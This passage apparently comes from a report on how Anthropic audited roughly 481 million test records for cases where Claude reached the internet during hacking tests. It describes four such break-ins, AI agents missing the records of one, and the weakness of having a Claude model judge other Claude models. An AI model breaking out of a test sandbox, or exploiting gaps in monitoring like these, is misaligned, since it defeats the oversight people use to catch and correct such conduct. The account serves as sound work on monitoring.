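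Anthropic used such a tool after an AI search missed relevant records. In July 2026 the company wanted to know whether Claude had reached the internet in other hacking tests. It used AI agents to find the relevant records, examined about 141,000 of them, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered records the agents had missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

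Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read the 9.2 million records (about 2%) that the search flagged and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. A pattern search can't tell a break-in from a harmless link, but it is unlikely to miss a whole group of records that contain ordinary web addresses. Claude's review is the weaker step, because a Claude model was judging the behaviour of other Claude models. If Claude were under suspicion, Anthropic could keep the pattern search, give the 9.2 million records to another company's model, and have people read a random sample of the records that model judged harmless.
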